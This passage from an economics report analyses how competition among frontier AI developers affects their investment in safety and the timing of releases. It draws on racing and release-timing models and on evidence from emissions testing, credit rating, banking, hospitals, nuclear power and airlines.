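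Safety effort is fixed in Gan's model, but the paper also tests what happens when every developer has to spend more on it. When the safety share of computing rises from 5% to 25%, developers race harder, and capability research rises from 50% to 75%. Risk falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited speed. An agreement that covers safety audits but not speed, like the White House accord of September 2026, would therefore not slow the race.

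The model also leaves out customers and governments. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), lets a developer take computing for safety research from its customers instead of from capability research. Doing so early in the takeoff cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, without delaying any new capability. But that paper has only one developer, so customers who get less computing cannot switch to a rival.

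A common rule for American developers would also leave Chinese ones free to continue. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. This is a reasonable argument for a modest slowdown, but a weaker one for Gan's common rule, which lengthens the takeoff by 51 months, because the best Chinese models are only months behind.

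### When a closer rival makes the leader less careful

Racing models are simpler when developers are equal, but real developers differ, and a policy that helps the weaker ones could make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues studied this with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

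In the model, θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 1, a 1% increase in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 1% for the same safety spending. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety.

Suppose one developer is better than its rival at turning computing into performance, and a government can give one of them cheaper computing. When θ is high, helping the weaker developer brings the two closer, and the leader responds by taking less care over safety. The weaker developer doesn't become careful, because it is still behind. Helping the leader reduces the pressure on it and is better for safety than helping the weaker developer. In one example, where the leader is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of computing, the safest policy at high θ is to subsidize neither.

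When θ is low, the advice can reverse, and helping the weaker developer can be safer. Making a system safe then reduces its performance only slightly, so both developers invest in safety, but a widening gap drives the weaker one to cut corners to keep up. The result also depends on whether any developer can cause a disaster or only the winner can.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the outcome arbitrarily safe. Once its rival can't compete, the favoured developer no longer has to worry about performance and can spend its subsidised computing on safety. But this result depends on the winner's reward being fixed. If better performance increased the reward, as it does for a company that sells models, a developer without rivals would still have some reason to put resources into performance instead of safety.

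Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes things worse, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. They solved many two-developer cases on a computer, so these patterns may not hold for every set of parameter values.

Changes in the number of developers and in the gap between them can therefore have opposite effects on risk. If the second- and third-placed developers merged, the market would have one fewer competitor, which lowers risk in most of these models. But the merged company would have more chips and might come closer to the leader, which raises risk. The HHI would rise whichever effect was larger.

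### Why the markup is missing

None of the three main models includes a price or a marginal cost. Armstrong and colleagues use the number of teams and how much worse it is to lose than to win as inputs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the number of companies, their resources and the value of being first. Gan uses the number of developers, the prize's share of industry value and how much a lead matters. A measured markup can affect the models' results only by changing one of these inputs.

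Raising all profits in the same proportion doesn't change π or the hurdle in Gan's formula. If the leader's prize and the business that every developer keeps both doubled, π would stay at 0.5 and the hurdle at 8.3%. The scale of profits doesn't matter in *Racing to Ruin* either. A monopolist in that model stops developing when the monthly risk of disaster reaches the percentage that another month would add to its profits. If another month adds 2%, it stops when the risk reaches 2% a month, whether its profits are $1 billion or $10 billion.

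The source of the profit matters more than its size. Suppose margins are high because customers are loyal to each developer, and this doubles B without changing the prize. With three developers, the hurdle in Gan's model falls from 8.3% to 5.8%. If instead only the leader has high margins, and this doubles the prize but not B, the hurdle rises to 10.8%, which is enough to push all three developers to the 95% limit. The Lerner index could be 0.6 in either case.

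Anthropic's accounts suggest that the prize for leading is large, since its newest versions bring in most of its revenue. A developer whose products are so short-lived keeps little of its revenue if it falls behind. But OpenAI earned billions in the third quarter of 2026 without leading in business sales, so a developer can lose the lead without losing everything.

Market shares are no better as a measure of N, because N in a racing model is the number of developers that could plausibly win the next round, however small their current sales. Menlo's figures for business API spending give an HHI of about 4,070, which corresponds to 2.5 equal sellers and a hurdle of 6.6%. Counting the five American frontier developers instead raises the hurdle to 12.5%, and adding Moonshot and DeepSeek raises it to 15.3%.

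The markup on chips does have a direct role in the model of Jensen and colleagues. If a supplier with market power charges more for computing, developers buy less of it for both performance and safety. If the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to extra computing. If both are 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling the computing used for each lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 29%, so a higher price would help. If θ is zero, the same doubling improves the odds by 41%, so a higher price would increase the risk. Nvidia's large share of chip sales could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier models.

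*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does include profits from customers in its model of a provider and the companies that build products on its system. Competition makes those companies invest more in safety than they would if they maximized their joint profit, but it also lowers the profits that pay for the investment. Higher subscription fees increase both the provider's profits and total safety spending. The model's measure of welfare covers only the companies and their customers, so the extra spending may not protect anyone else.

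## Release timing and the choice to rush or wait

A developer with a finished system must choose whether to release it now or test it longer. By testing longer, it can learn more about whether the system is safe, but a rival may release first and take the customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two companies over two periods and finds that competition can make them release too early or wait too long.

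### What each company knows

Each company's system is unsafe with the same known probability, and neither company knows whether its own is safe. A company that releases in the first period learns whether its system is safe, because an unsafe one causes an accident at once. After an accident, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. A company that waits tests its system instead. Safe systems always pass, and unsafe ones usually fail. Each company keeps its test result private but can see what happens to a rival that releases.

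If one company releases a safe system first and the other enters the market later, the first keeps more than half of the customers, which Choi and colleagues call the first-mover advantage. The two systems' risks may also be correlated, since developers build them in similar ways. At a correlation of 1, either both systems are safe or both are unsafe.

The benchmark is the release plan that the two companies would choose if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit. Any departure from that plan is an effect of competition.

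### Rushing and waiting too long

Suppose a safe system earns $10 billion per period and an unsafe one costs its developer $10 billion. If both companies sell, they split the profit or loss. Suppose also that the systems have a 59% chance of being unsafe, the correlation is 1, and both periods count equally.

- If both release now, each expects 0.41 × 10 − 0.59 × 5 = $1.15 billion.
- If both wait and the tests catch 90% of unsafe systems, each expects 0.41 × 5 − 0.59 × (0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 5) = $1.49 billion. The bracket covers the cases in which only its own test misses the problem (9%) and in which both tests do (1%).
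- If one releases alone and later keeps 95% of the customers, it expects 0.41 × (10 + 9.5) − 0.59 × 10 = $2.10 billion. The company that waited expects 0.41 × 0.5 = $0.21 billion.

Each company earns more by releasing than by waiting, whatever the other does, so both release. Both would earn more if both waited. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows vary the quality of the tests and the first-mover advantage. The amounts are each company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

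| Unsafe systems that tests catch | Customers the first company keeps | Both release | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.10 | 0.21 | Both release, though waiting would pay more |
| 90% | 60% | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.66 | 1.64 | Both wait, which pays most |
| 80% | 95% | 1.15 | 0.99 | 2.10 | 0.21 | Both release, which pays most |
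| 80% | 60% | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.64 | Both wait, though releasing would pay more |

In this example, what the companies do depends only on the first-mover advantage, while what would have been best for them depends only on the quality of the tests. In the last row, the tests are poor enough that a real release is the better way to learn. But because the systems are identical, each company can learn just as much from its rival's release without the risk, so both wait and neither releases.

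The outcome can also depend on what each company expects its rival to do. If the tests catch 90% of unsafe systems and the first company keeps 75% of the customers, a company earns more by releasing if its rival releases ($1.15 billion against $1.03 billion) and more by waiting if its rival waits ($1.49 billion against $1.28 billion). Choi and colleagues attribute early release in such cases to the fear of missing out. In the example, this fear can lead to early release when the first company keeps between 72% and 80% of the customers. Above 80%, both companies release whatever they expect.

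When tests are good, companies with similar systems are more likely to rush. Suppose the tests are perfect and the first company to release keeps 95% of the customers. Releasing alone without testing then costs an expected $1.8 billion in the first period. Being first pays off only if both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no competitor to be ahead of. The chance that both are safe is 41% if the systems are identical, which makes the expected gain from being first $1.85 billion, and 17% if their risks are independent, which makes it $0.76 billion. The gain exceeds the cost only when the systems are identical, so companies rush in that case and wait when the risks are independent.

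The example needs such a high chance of an accident (59%) only because it sets the loss equal to one period's profit. The timing problem arises only when immediate release loses money on average. If the loss is nine times the profit, that happens whenever the chance of an accident is above 10%. At very high risk the distortions disappear, because neither company releases early whether they compete or coordinate.

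### One developer compared with two

Joint profit leaves out customers' benefits and the harm to outsiders. Suppose a safe system is worth another $20 billion per period to customers, and an accident does $30 billion of harm, of which the developer pays $10 billion. The developer then receives a third of the benefits and pays for a third of the harm, so a single developer would choose the release date that is best for society. Two competing developers may rush instead, which in the first row of the table costs society about $2 billion on average.

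In the last row, waiting too long costs society about $1 billion, but that result is sensitive to the assumed harm from an accident. If an accident did more than about $33 billion of harm and the developer still paid only $10 billion, society would be better off if both developers waited, so their reluctance to go first would protect the public.

A single developer with one system would wait in all four rows. If tests catch 90% of unsafe systems, its risk of an accident would be 6%. With two companies, the risk would be 59% if both rushed and 11% if both waited, because an accident can happen if either company's test misses the problem. Competition therefore adds risk here even when nobody rushes, unless the companies share their test results.

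But a single developer learns from fewer releases. If the risks of two systems are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is safe, compared with 41% for one system, and releasing both shows which are safe. A single developer could get this benefit only by building two different systems.

Lower margins would not necessarily stop companies from rushing. In an extension of the model, competition also reduces profit per customer. Each company then gains less from releasing early, but the companies' joint gain from early release falls faster. For one range of moderate risks, Choi and colleagues find that premature release becomes more common as a result.

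### Keeping pace with safety research

Developers can also slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose their development speed at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed pace slower than the companies' top speed. The companies face no danger while the more advanced system is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and pausing doesn't remove that danger until the threshold catches up.

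Suppose development at full speed raises a company's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and the threshold rises at half that speed. If both companies race, each company's profit grows by 10% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, each company's profit grows by 5% a year. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant, there are three possibilities.

- Below 5% a year, racing pays both companies more than pacing, and no equilibrium keeps them at the threshold.
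- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10%, pacing is stable and racing is not. A company slightly ahead would rather slow to the threshold while its rival catches up, because the growth it gives up is worth less than the risk it avoids.

A risk low enough for companies to race can still be high for everyone else. If the risk of a disaster were 4% a year, both companies would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about a third. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society.

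Faster safety research reduces danger and makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, because the companies would give up less growth by pacing. But pacing may never begin if the leading system is already far above the threshold, because safety research would take so long to catch up that the leader would prefer to keep racing.

In the middle range, companies can keep pacing because each threatens to race forever once it sees the other break away. The threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress. In the example, a company that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed work before its rival can react. If companies discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing survives a reaction delay of about 4.7 years when the risk is 7% a year, but only about one year when the risk is 5.5%. When the risk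 is above 10%, pacing survives any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, which assumes that stopping is permanent, also compares two rivals with a company whose rival never got started. With one set of values from the paper, the company without a rival stops after 1.9 units of progress, while two evenly matched companies can go on to 3.5, where the rate of disaster is almost twice as high. They go further still if they are slow to detect that the other has stopped, because each would like to stop second. Faster detection has a drawback too, since each company then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

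### When waiting offers no protection

A company that waits in the model by Choi and colleagues avoids the cost of its rival's accident. That fits a faulty product, but if a developer lost control of a very capable system, its rivals would suffer too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* studies a race with this kind of danger. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of releasing it, D each company's loss in a disaster and S the share of V that goes to the company that comes second. The expected payoffs are

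First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a company compares them. Going first has the higher payoff whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that π is 80%, I is $10 billion, D is $100 billion and the second company gets nothing. Going first is better than going second when V exceeds $12.5 billion, but releasing makes an expected profit only when V exceeds $37.5 billion. If V is $30 billion, the first company expects to lose $6 billion and the second $20 billion, so each rushes to be first. Doubling D would leave the $12.5 billion threshold unchanged but raise the break-even value to $62.5 billion, so companies would release at an expected loss over a wider range of V.

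This argument compares releasing first only with releasing second. If neither company released, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing $6 billion. Two companies that trusted each other to wait would therefore both wait, and a larger potential disaster would give them more reason to. The conclusion that the size of the disaster doesn't matter holds only if each company expects its rival to release soon. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies also race at an expected loss, because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a rival's disaster.

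Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to rush. If the second company got 40% of V, the threshold for rushing would rise from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion, the value at which release breaks even for the two companies combined. Confidence in one's own safety work has the opposite effect. A company that puts its own chance of a safe release at 80% and its rival's at 75% would go first once V exceeds $6.25 billion. A larger potential disaster would lower that threshold further, so the companies most worried about catastrophe could be the quickest to release.

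### What decides the case for frontier AI in 2026

The first-mover advantage seems to differ between markets. ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot, still leads among consumers, while OpenAI has lost its early lead in business sales. Even there, second place is worth far more than in the preemption example, where it is worth nothing. Developers therefore seem less likely to rush a release for business customers than for chatbot consumers, who have switched providers less.

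Choi and colleagues expect a substantial advantage from user data, switching costs and faster research. They also cite economists who think the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when learning soon levels off. Developers can gain the advantage from faster research without a release, so it gives them more reason to race in private than to release early.

Frontier models probably share many flaws. Developers use related methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes train on one another's outputs. Outsiders could measure the similarity by running the same safety tests on every developer's model and checking whether the models fail the same ones. If they do, one company's accident is a warning to all of them, and a short delay after a rival's release could be very useful. But developers learn less from a release than the two-period model assumes, because some dangerous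 flaws may take months to appear. Moonshot and DeepSeek also can't withdraw a model once they have published its parameters, so they can't limit the damage after a bad release as companies in the two-period model do.

Rivals can examine a released model the same day, but they can't see what a developer is running internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay before rivals find out. In the pacing example, a shorter delay would matter most when the risk is only slightly above the level at which the companies prefer pacing to racing.

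## Profit margins, reputation and safety in other industries

In the racing models, future profit makes developers hurry because it goes to whoever finishes first. Future profit can also make a seller careful, because an accident may drive away customers who would have kept buying. Economists worked out the logic of this second effect around 1980. Since then, others have studied how competition and profit affected care in industries that keep records of failed inspections, defaults and deaths.

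### The quality-assuring price

When buyers can't check quality before they pay, a seller can promise good work and deliver bad work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that a price well above cost can prevent this, even if no court enforces the promise and the seller places no value on honesty. A seller that charges the competitive price makes no profit on its customers, so it loses nothing when they discover the poor quality and leave. A seller keeps its promise only if its expected profit from future sales is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

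Suppose careful service costs c per unit and careless service costs k. The price is p, the yearly interest rate is r, and each year there is a chance d that customers discover the carelessness and leave for good.

- A careful seller earns p − c every year, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today.
- A careless seller earns p − k until customers find out, which is worth (p − k)(1 + r)/(r + d).

Being careful pays at least as well when

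p ≥ c + (r/d) × (c − k)

The right side is the quality-assuring price. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) developed the theory of such prices. Its working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains the formula for when discovery is certain (d = 1) and shows how slow discovery raises the price.

In the running example, a developer spends $4 on computing per million tokens. Suppose it could secretly cut that to $3 by running a smaller model than it advertises, and that the interest rate is 20%.

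| Chance per year that customers find out | Lowest price that keeps the developer honest | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.20 | 1.05 |
| 10% | $6.00 | 1.5 |
| 2% | $14.00 | 3.5 |

At a price of $10, the developer stays honest if the yearly chance of discovery is at least 3.3%. A company that hosts an open-weight model for $4.20 would cheat unless discovery were certain, which may be why some hosts sell compressed versions. If only half the customers left after a discovery, it would have the same effect as halving d, and the price needed in the 10% row would be $8.

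The profit that deters cheating is what remains after every cost the seller could stop paying. If training counts as one of those costs, Anthropic's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 8% of revenue, or 80 cents on a $10 price. With a 10% chance of discovery, 80 cents deters only shortcuts that save less than 40 cents, while the full $6 margin over computing costs would deter any that save less than $3. Expected growth offsets part of this difference because, according to Klein and Leffler, a seller whose demand is growing has more future sales to lose and so needs a smaller premium.

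Their theory also explains how a seller can earn no economic rent and still be careful. High prices attract new sellers, who can't win customers by charging less because buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. They compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a brand or specialised equipment. This spending eventually uses up the extra profit, but each seller still has an investment to protect. A finished training run is a similar investment, though only for the months before a newer model replaces it.

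Reputation stops disciplining a seller if everyone knows when the seller will close. It would cheat in its last period, so buyers would pay only for the lowest quality then. That leaves it no future profit to protect in the period before, so it would cheat then too, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this. A developer that is running out of money, or that expects the race to end within a year or two, is uncomfortably close to its last period.

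A minimum quality standard lowers the price needed for reputation to sustain high quality. If a regulator's rules meant that careless service cost at least $3.50 to provide, the quality-assuring price in the 10% row would fall from $6 to $5, because firms would save less by cheating. Shapiro shows that such a standard benefits buyers who want high quality and harms those who would have preferred something cheaper. He also names safety features as an example of quality that buyers may find hard to judge even after buying the product.

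### How a monopolist can choose the wrong quality

A seller with high margins may choose the wrong level of quality even when customers can fully observe it. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, explained that prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway. A seller that charges one price therefore sets quality to suit the customers who are close to leaving.

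For example, ten customers would each pay up to $10 for a model that costs $4 per customer to run, so a monopolist earns $60. A feature that makes the model more reliable costs $2 per customer. Nine of the customers value it at $2.50 each and the tenth values it at $1, so it is worth $23.50 in total and costs $20.

- If the monopolist adds the feature and charges $11, it keeps all ten customers and earns $50.
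- If it charges $12.50, it loses the tenth customer and earns $58.50.

A firm can leave out a feature that is worth more than it costs because it earns more without it. It can also add features that cost more than they are worth when the customers closest to leaving value them most.

Selling two versions would solve the problem in this example. The monopolist could charge nine customers $12.50 and the tenth $10, and earn $64.50. AI developers do sell several versions, but *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) shows that this doesn't fully solve the problem. In its model, a company pays to develop its best product and can then copy or degrade it for free. The monopolist invests too little in the best version and gives some buyers a worse one, though it would invest even less if it could sell only one version.

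In this model, companies invest even less in top quality under competition than a monopolist would. Competition drives the price of the second-best product to zero, so a company can charge only for how much better its own product is. However, more buyers get an undegraded version. If safety research resembled other investment in quality, a monopolist would do too little of it and competing developers would do even less. The model covers only quality that buyers want, so it leaves out safety measures that protect other people.

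### Car inspections

The clearest evidence that competition can make sellers lax comes from garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and a garage that failed a car risked losing the owner's repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to return to the garage the next year.

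"Customer-Driven Misconduct" studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional rival raised it by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points. At the low end, that means about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed for each additional rival.

Their other comparisons make it hard to blame anything but cheating for customers' sake.

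- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- A rule change made the test harder to fake for cars from model year 2001 onwards. Competition raised pass rates for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars seldom switched garages, and competition didn't raise their pass rates.
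- Garages less than a year old responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones.

The effect of one rival is small compared with how much cheating there already was. Earlier studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages passed 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed. A local monopoly would therefore not have made inspections honest.

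Carmakers cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more cheating when competition was stronger, measured by the company's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. The study used measurements from cars on the road because Volkswagen had installed devices that could detect laboratory tests.

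### Credit ratings

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower pays for the grade and wants a high one, but investors, who use it for free, want it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

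Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) compared industries where Fitch gained more market share with industries where it gained less. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ones where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. One of their explanations, which Klein and Leffler would also give, is that the older agencies had less future profit to protect.

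Becker and Milbourn's finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang's *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for fixed differences between industries and used Fitch's 1995 shares to predict its later growth, so the dispute is over how much such controls leave unexplained.

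*Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019), a later study with a larger sample, examined S&P's ratings of companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. When S&P's regional market share was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, its ratings were 0.64 notches lower in the United States and 1.34 notches lower elsewhere. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A−. The paper also found that after American regulators officially recognized JCR, a Japanese agency, in 2007, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose compared with its ratings elsewhere in the region.

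The Japanese case is less clear-cut than it looks, because JCR's own share fell from about 70% to 60% after 2007 (HKUST, 2023). Strict ratings also aren't necessarily accurate. Hung and colleagues found that default rates didn't rise as ratings became harsher, and that companies with lower ratings than their finances predicted went on to borrow less. An agency with market power may protect its reputation by being too pessimistic, because investors blame it for missed defaults but hardly notice when it underrates good borrowers.

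*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds signs that DBRS, a smaller credit rating agency, used lenient ratings of government debt to win business, and that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to do so.

Whether this is a failure of competition depends on whom competition is supposed to serve. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson, 2014) argues that competition among rating agencies seems to work if its purpose is to meet customers' needs, because the customers are the borrowers, who want higher ratings.

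### Banks

A bank that fails loses its charter, or licence to operate, and the future profits that come with it. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this to explain why American banks began to fail in large numbers in the 1980s after decades of stability. Deposit insurance had always encouraged risk, since depositors had no reason to leave a reckless bank and premiums didn't rise with a bank's risk. While rules protected banks from competition, their charters were too valuable to risk losing. As competition reduced their profits, banks held less capital to absorb losses and made riskier loans. The data, described in an earlier version of the paper (Keeley, 1988), cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

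John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued in 2005 that this account overlooks borrowers. A bank with market power charges more for loans, and companies that owe more interest take bigger risks to pay it. A concentrated banking system could then have riskier borrowers and more bank failures.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two arguments in 2010. Suppose a bank pays 4% for its money and recovers nothing from loans that default. If it charges 10%, it can survive the default of 5.5% of its loans. If competition forces it down to 6%, it can survive only 1.9%. But loans at lower rates default less often. In their model, the net effect of an extra competitor is to make banks safer when there are very few of them and riskier when there are already many.

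The best causal evidence comes from nineteenth-century US banking. Under the law at the time, opening a national bank took more capital in towns above a certain population. In a 2022 study, Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck compared towns on either side of the threshold. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew faster, but the banks took more risk and were more likely to fail. This was decades before federal deposit insurance, so insurance can't be the only reason competition makes banks take risks.

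### Hospitals, nuclear plants and airlines

English hospitals improved when they faced more competition. In 2006 the National Health Service began to let patients choose their hospital, while paying hospitals a fixed price per treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper (2013) compared hospitals with many potential rivals to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Where market concentration, measured by the HHI, was 10% lower, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by about 3%, and the hospitals spent no more.

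Under an earlier reform, in the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from the bodies that bought care, and prices were negotiable. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, which buyers could see, but more of their heart-attack patients died. Nobody published death rates at the time. The hospitals apparently shortened waits by taking resources from aspects of care that buyers didn't measure.

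Nuclear power offers a test of how profit-seeking affects safety, since the plants didn't have to win individual customers through safety. Starting in the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. A 2014 study by Catherine Hausman compared the sold reactors with unsold ones and found that safety didn't deteriorate and that some measures improved.

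One reason is that an unplanned shutdown is a commercial problem as well as a safety one, since an idle reactor earns nothing while most of its costs continue. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the sales raised reactors' output by about 10%, mainly by shortening shutdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept its own inspectors at every plant, whoever owned it. But Hausman's data cover minor events, and no reactor in the sample melted down, so they can't show whether the new owners changed the risk of a disaster.

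The evidence on airlines is mixed. Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that more profitable ones had fewer accidents in later years, mainly among the smaller carriers. Low profit may lead an airline to save on maintenance or training. Yet accident rates kept falling after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, despite the competition that followed. Peter Madsen (2013) found that accidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets, rather than at the least profitable ones. An airline may be more tempted to cut costs when doing so would let it just reach its target than when it would miss the target anyway.

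### What separates the cases

The number of sellers explains little by itself. New York's vehicle inspection garages and England's hospitals both faced fixed prices and could compete only on quality. Competition led garages to pass more cars that should have failed, because that was what drivers wanted. In hospitals, where patients wanted to survive, it reduced deaths.

| Industry | What the paying customer wants | Who bears the harm | Can the customer see quality? | Outside check | Effect of competition or lower profit |
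|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A pass | People who breathe the air | Yes, leniency is visible | Occasional audits | More false passes |
| Bond ratings | A high rating | Investors | Yes, leniency is visible | Weak until about 2006 | Worse ratings, or no change |
| Banks | Cheap loans, safe deposits | Deposit insurer, other banks | Hardly | Capital rules | Usually more risk |
| Hospitals after 2006 | To recover | The patient | Partly | Fixed prices, inspections | Fewer deaths |
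| Nuclear plants | Steady, cheap power | Neighbours | No | Inspectors on site | No harm, some gains |
| Airlines | A safe, cheap flight | Passengers and the airline | Hardly | Safety rules and inspections | Lower profit, more accidents at small carriers |

Competition did the most damage to safety where customers benefited from carelessness and other people bore the harm. Nuclear reactors were reasonably safe for the public even though customers had no idea how well the plants were run, but the plants had inspectors, and their owners lost money whenever something broke.

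### Where frontier AI falls

Frontier developers sell several kinds of safety at once, and each resembles a different industry in the table.

Protecting the customer's work is most like the case of the hospitals after 2006. A business that uses a model every day soon notices wrong answers or leaked data, and most businesses already pay more than one supplier. When discovery is nearly certain, a markup of 1.05 is enough in the example. Anthropic's average markup over computing was probably between 2 and 5 in the third quarter of 2026, so more concentration would add little to the incentive to provide this kind of safety and could even weaken it. As Hung and colleagues note about rating agencies, a seller with too much market power may stop worrying about its reputation because its customers have nowhere else to go.

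Blocking misuse is closer to the emissions test. Customers who want help with a cyberattack prefer a lenient developer, and so do some legitimate customers who are tired of refusals. If developers behave like garages, new ones with few customers would be the most lenient. The pressure to be lenient should be weaker than it was in New York, because AI developers can also compete on price. The garage study also suggests that making tests harder to fake could be an alternative to having fewer sellers, since competition had almost no effect on cars whose test was hard to fake.

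Customers can't see the risk of losing control of a system, just as they can't see the condition of a reactor or a bank's loans. If they had a 2% chance each year of discovering that a developer had skipped safety research, the example would require a markup of 3.5, which is within the range estimated for Anthropic. But Anthropic's margin would be far too thin if training were counted as a running cost. And if customers didn't care about a risk that falls mostly on others, no markup would be high enough. The protein researchers that Hill and Stein studied had a similar problem, because racing reduced the quality of their work in ways that journals didn't punish.

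High prices may also move risk elsewhere, much as Boyd and De Nicolò described for banks. A dominant developer that charges more would push some customers towards open-weight models, which no developer supervises after release.

Outside checks on frontier AI are much weaker than in nuclear power or aviation. Anthropic accepts independent evaluators in its offices, but they have no legal power to stop a release, whereas a nuclear regulator can stop a reactor. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators will have the same conflict of interest as rating agencies, and more competition among evaluators could make it worse. Having a regulator choose the evaluator, or paying evaluators from a common fund financed by a fee on every developer, would remove that conflict without changing the number of developers.

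## What frontier developers have done under competition

Published policies show that developers have made some safety promises depend on what rivals do. It is much harder to tell whether competition has changed how much safety work they do, because only about seven companies build frontier models and outsiders mostly see the parts of that work the companies choose to publish. By contrast, economists could compare thousands of New York garages because the state recorded every emissions test.

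### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on competitors to its version, the Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

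Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause makes the least careful developer a reference point for the others, and each additional developer makes it more likely that one of them will release a badly protected system. But OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should know when it uses the clause. The company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document on legal requirements.

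The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society much less if only one developer adopts them. Google's own adoption of these safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

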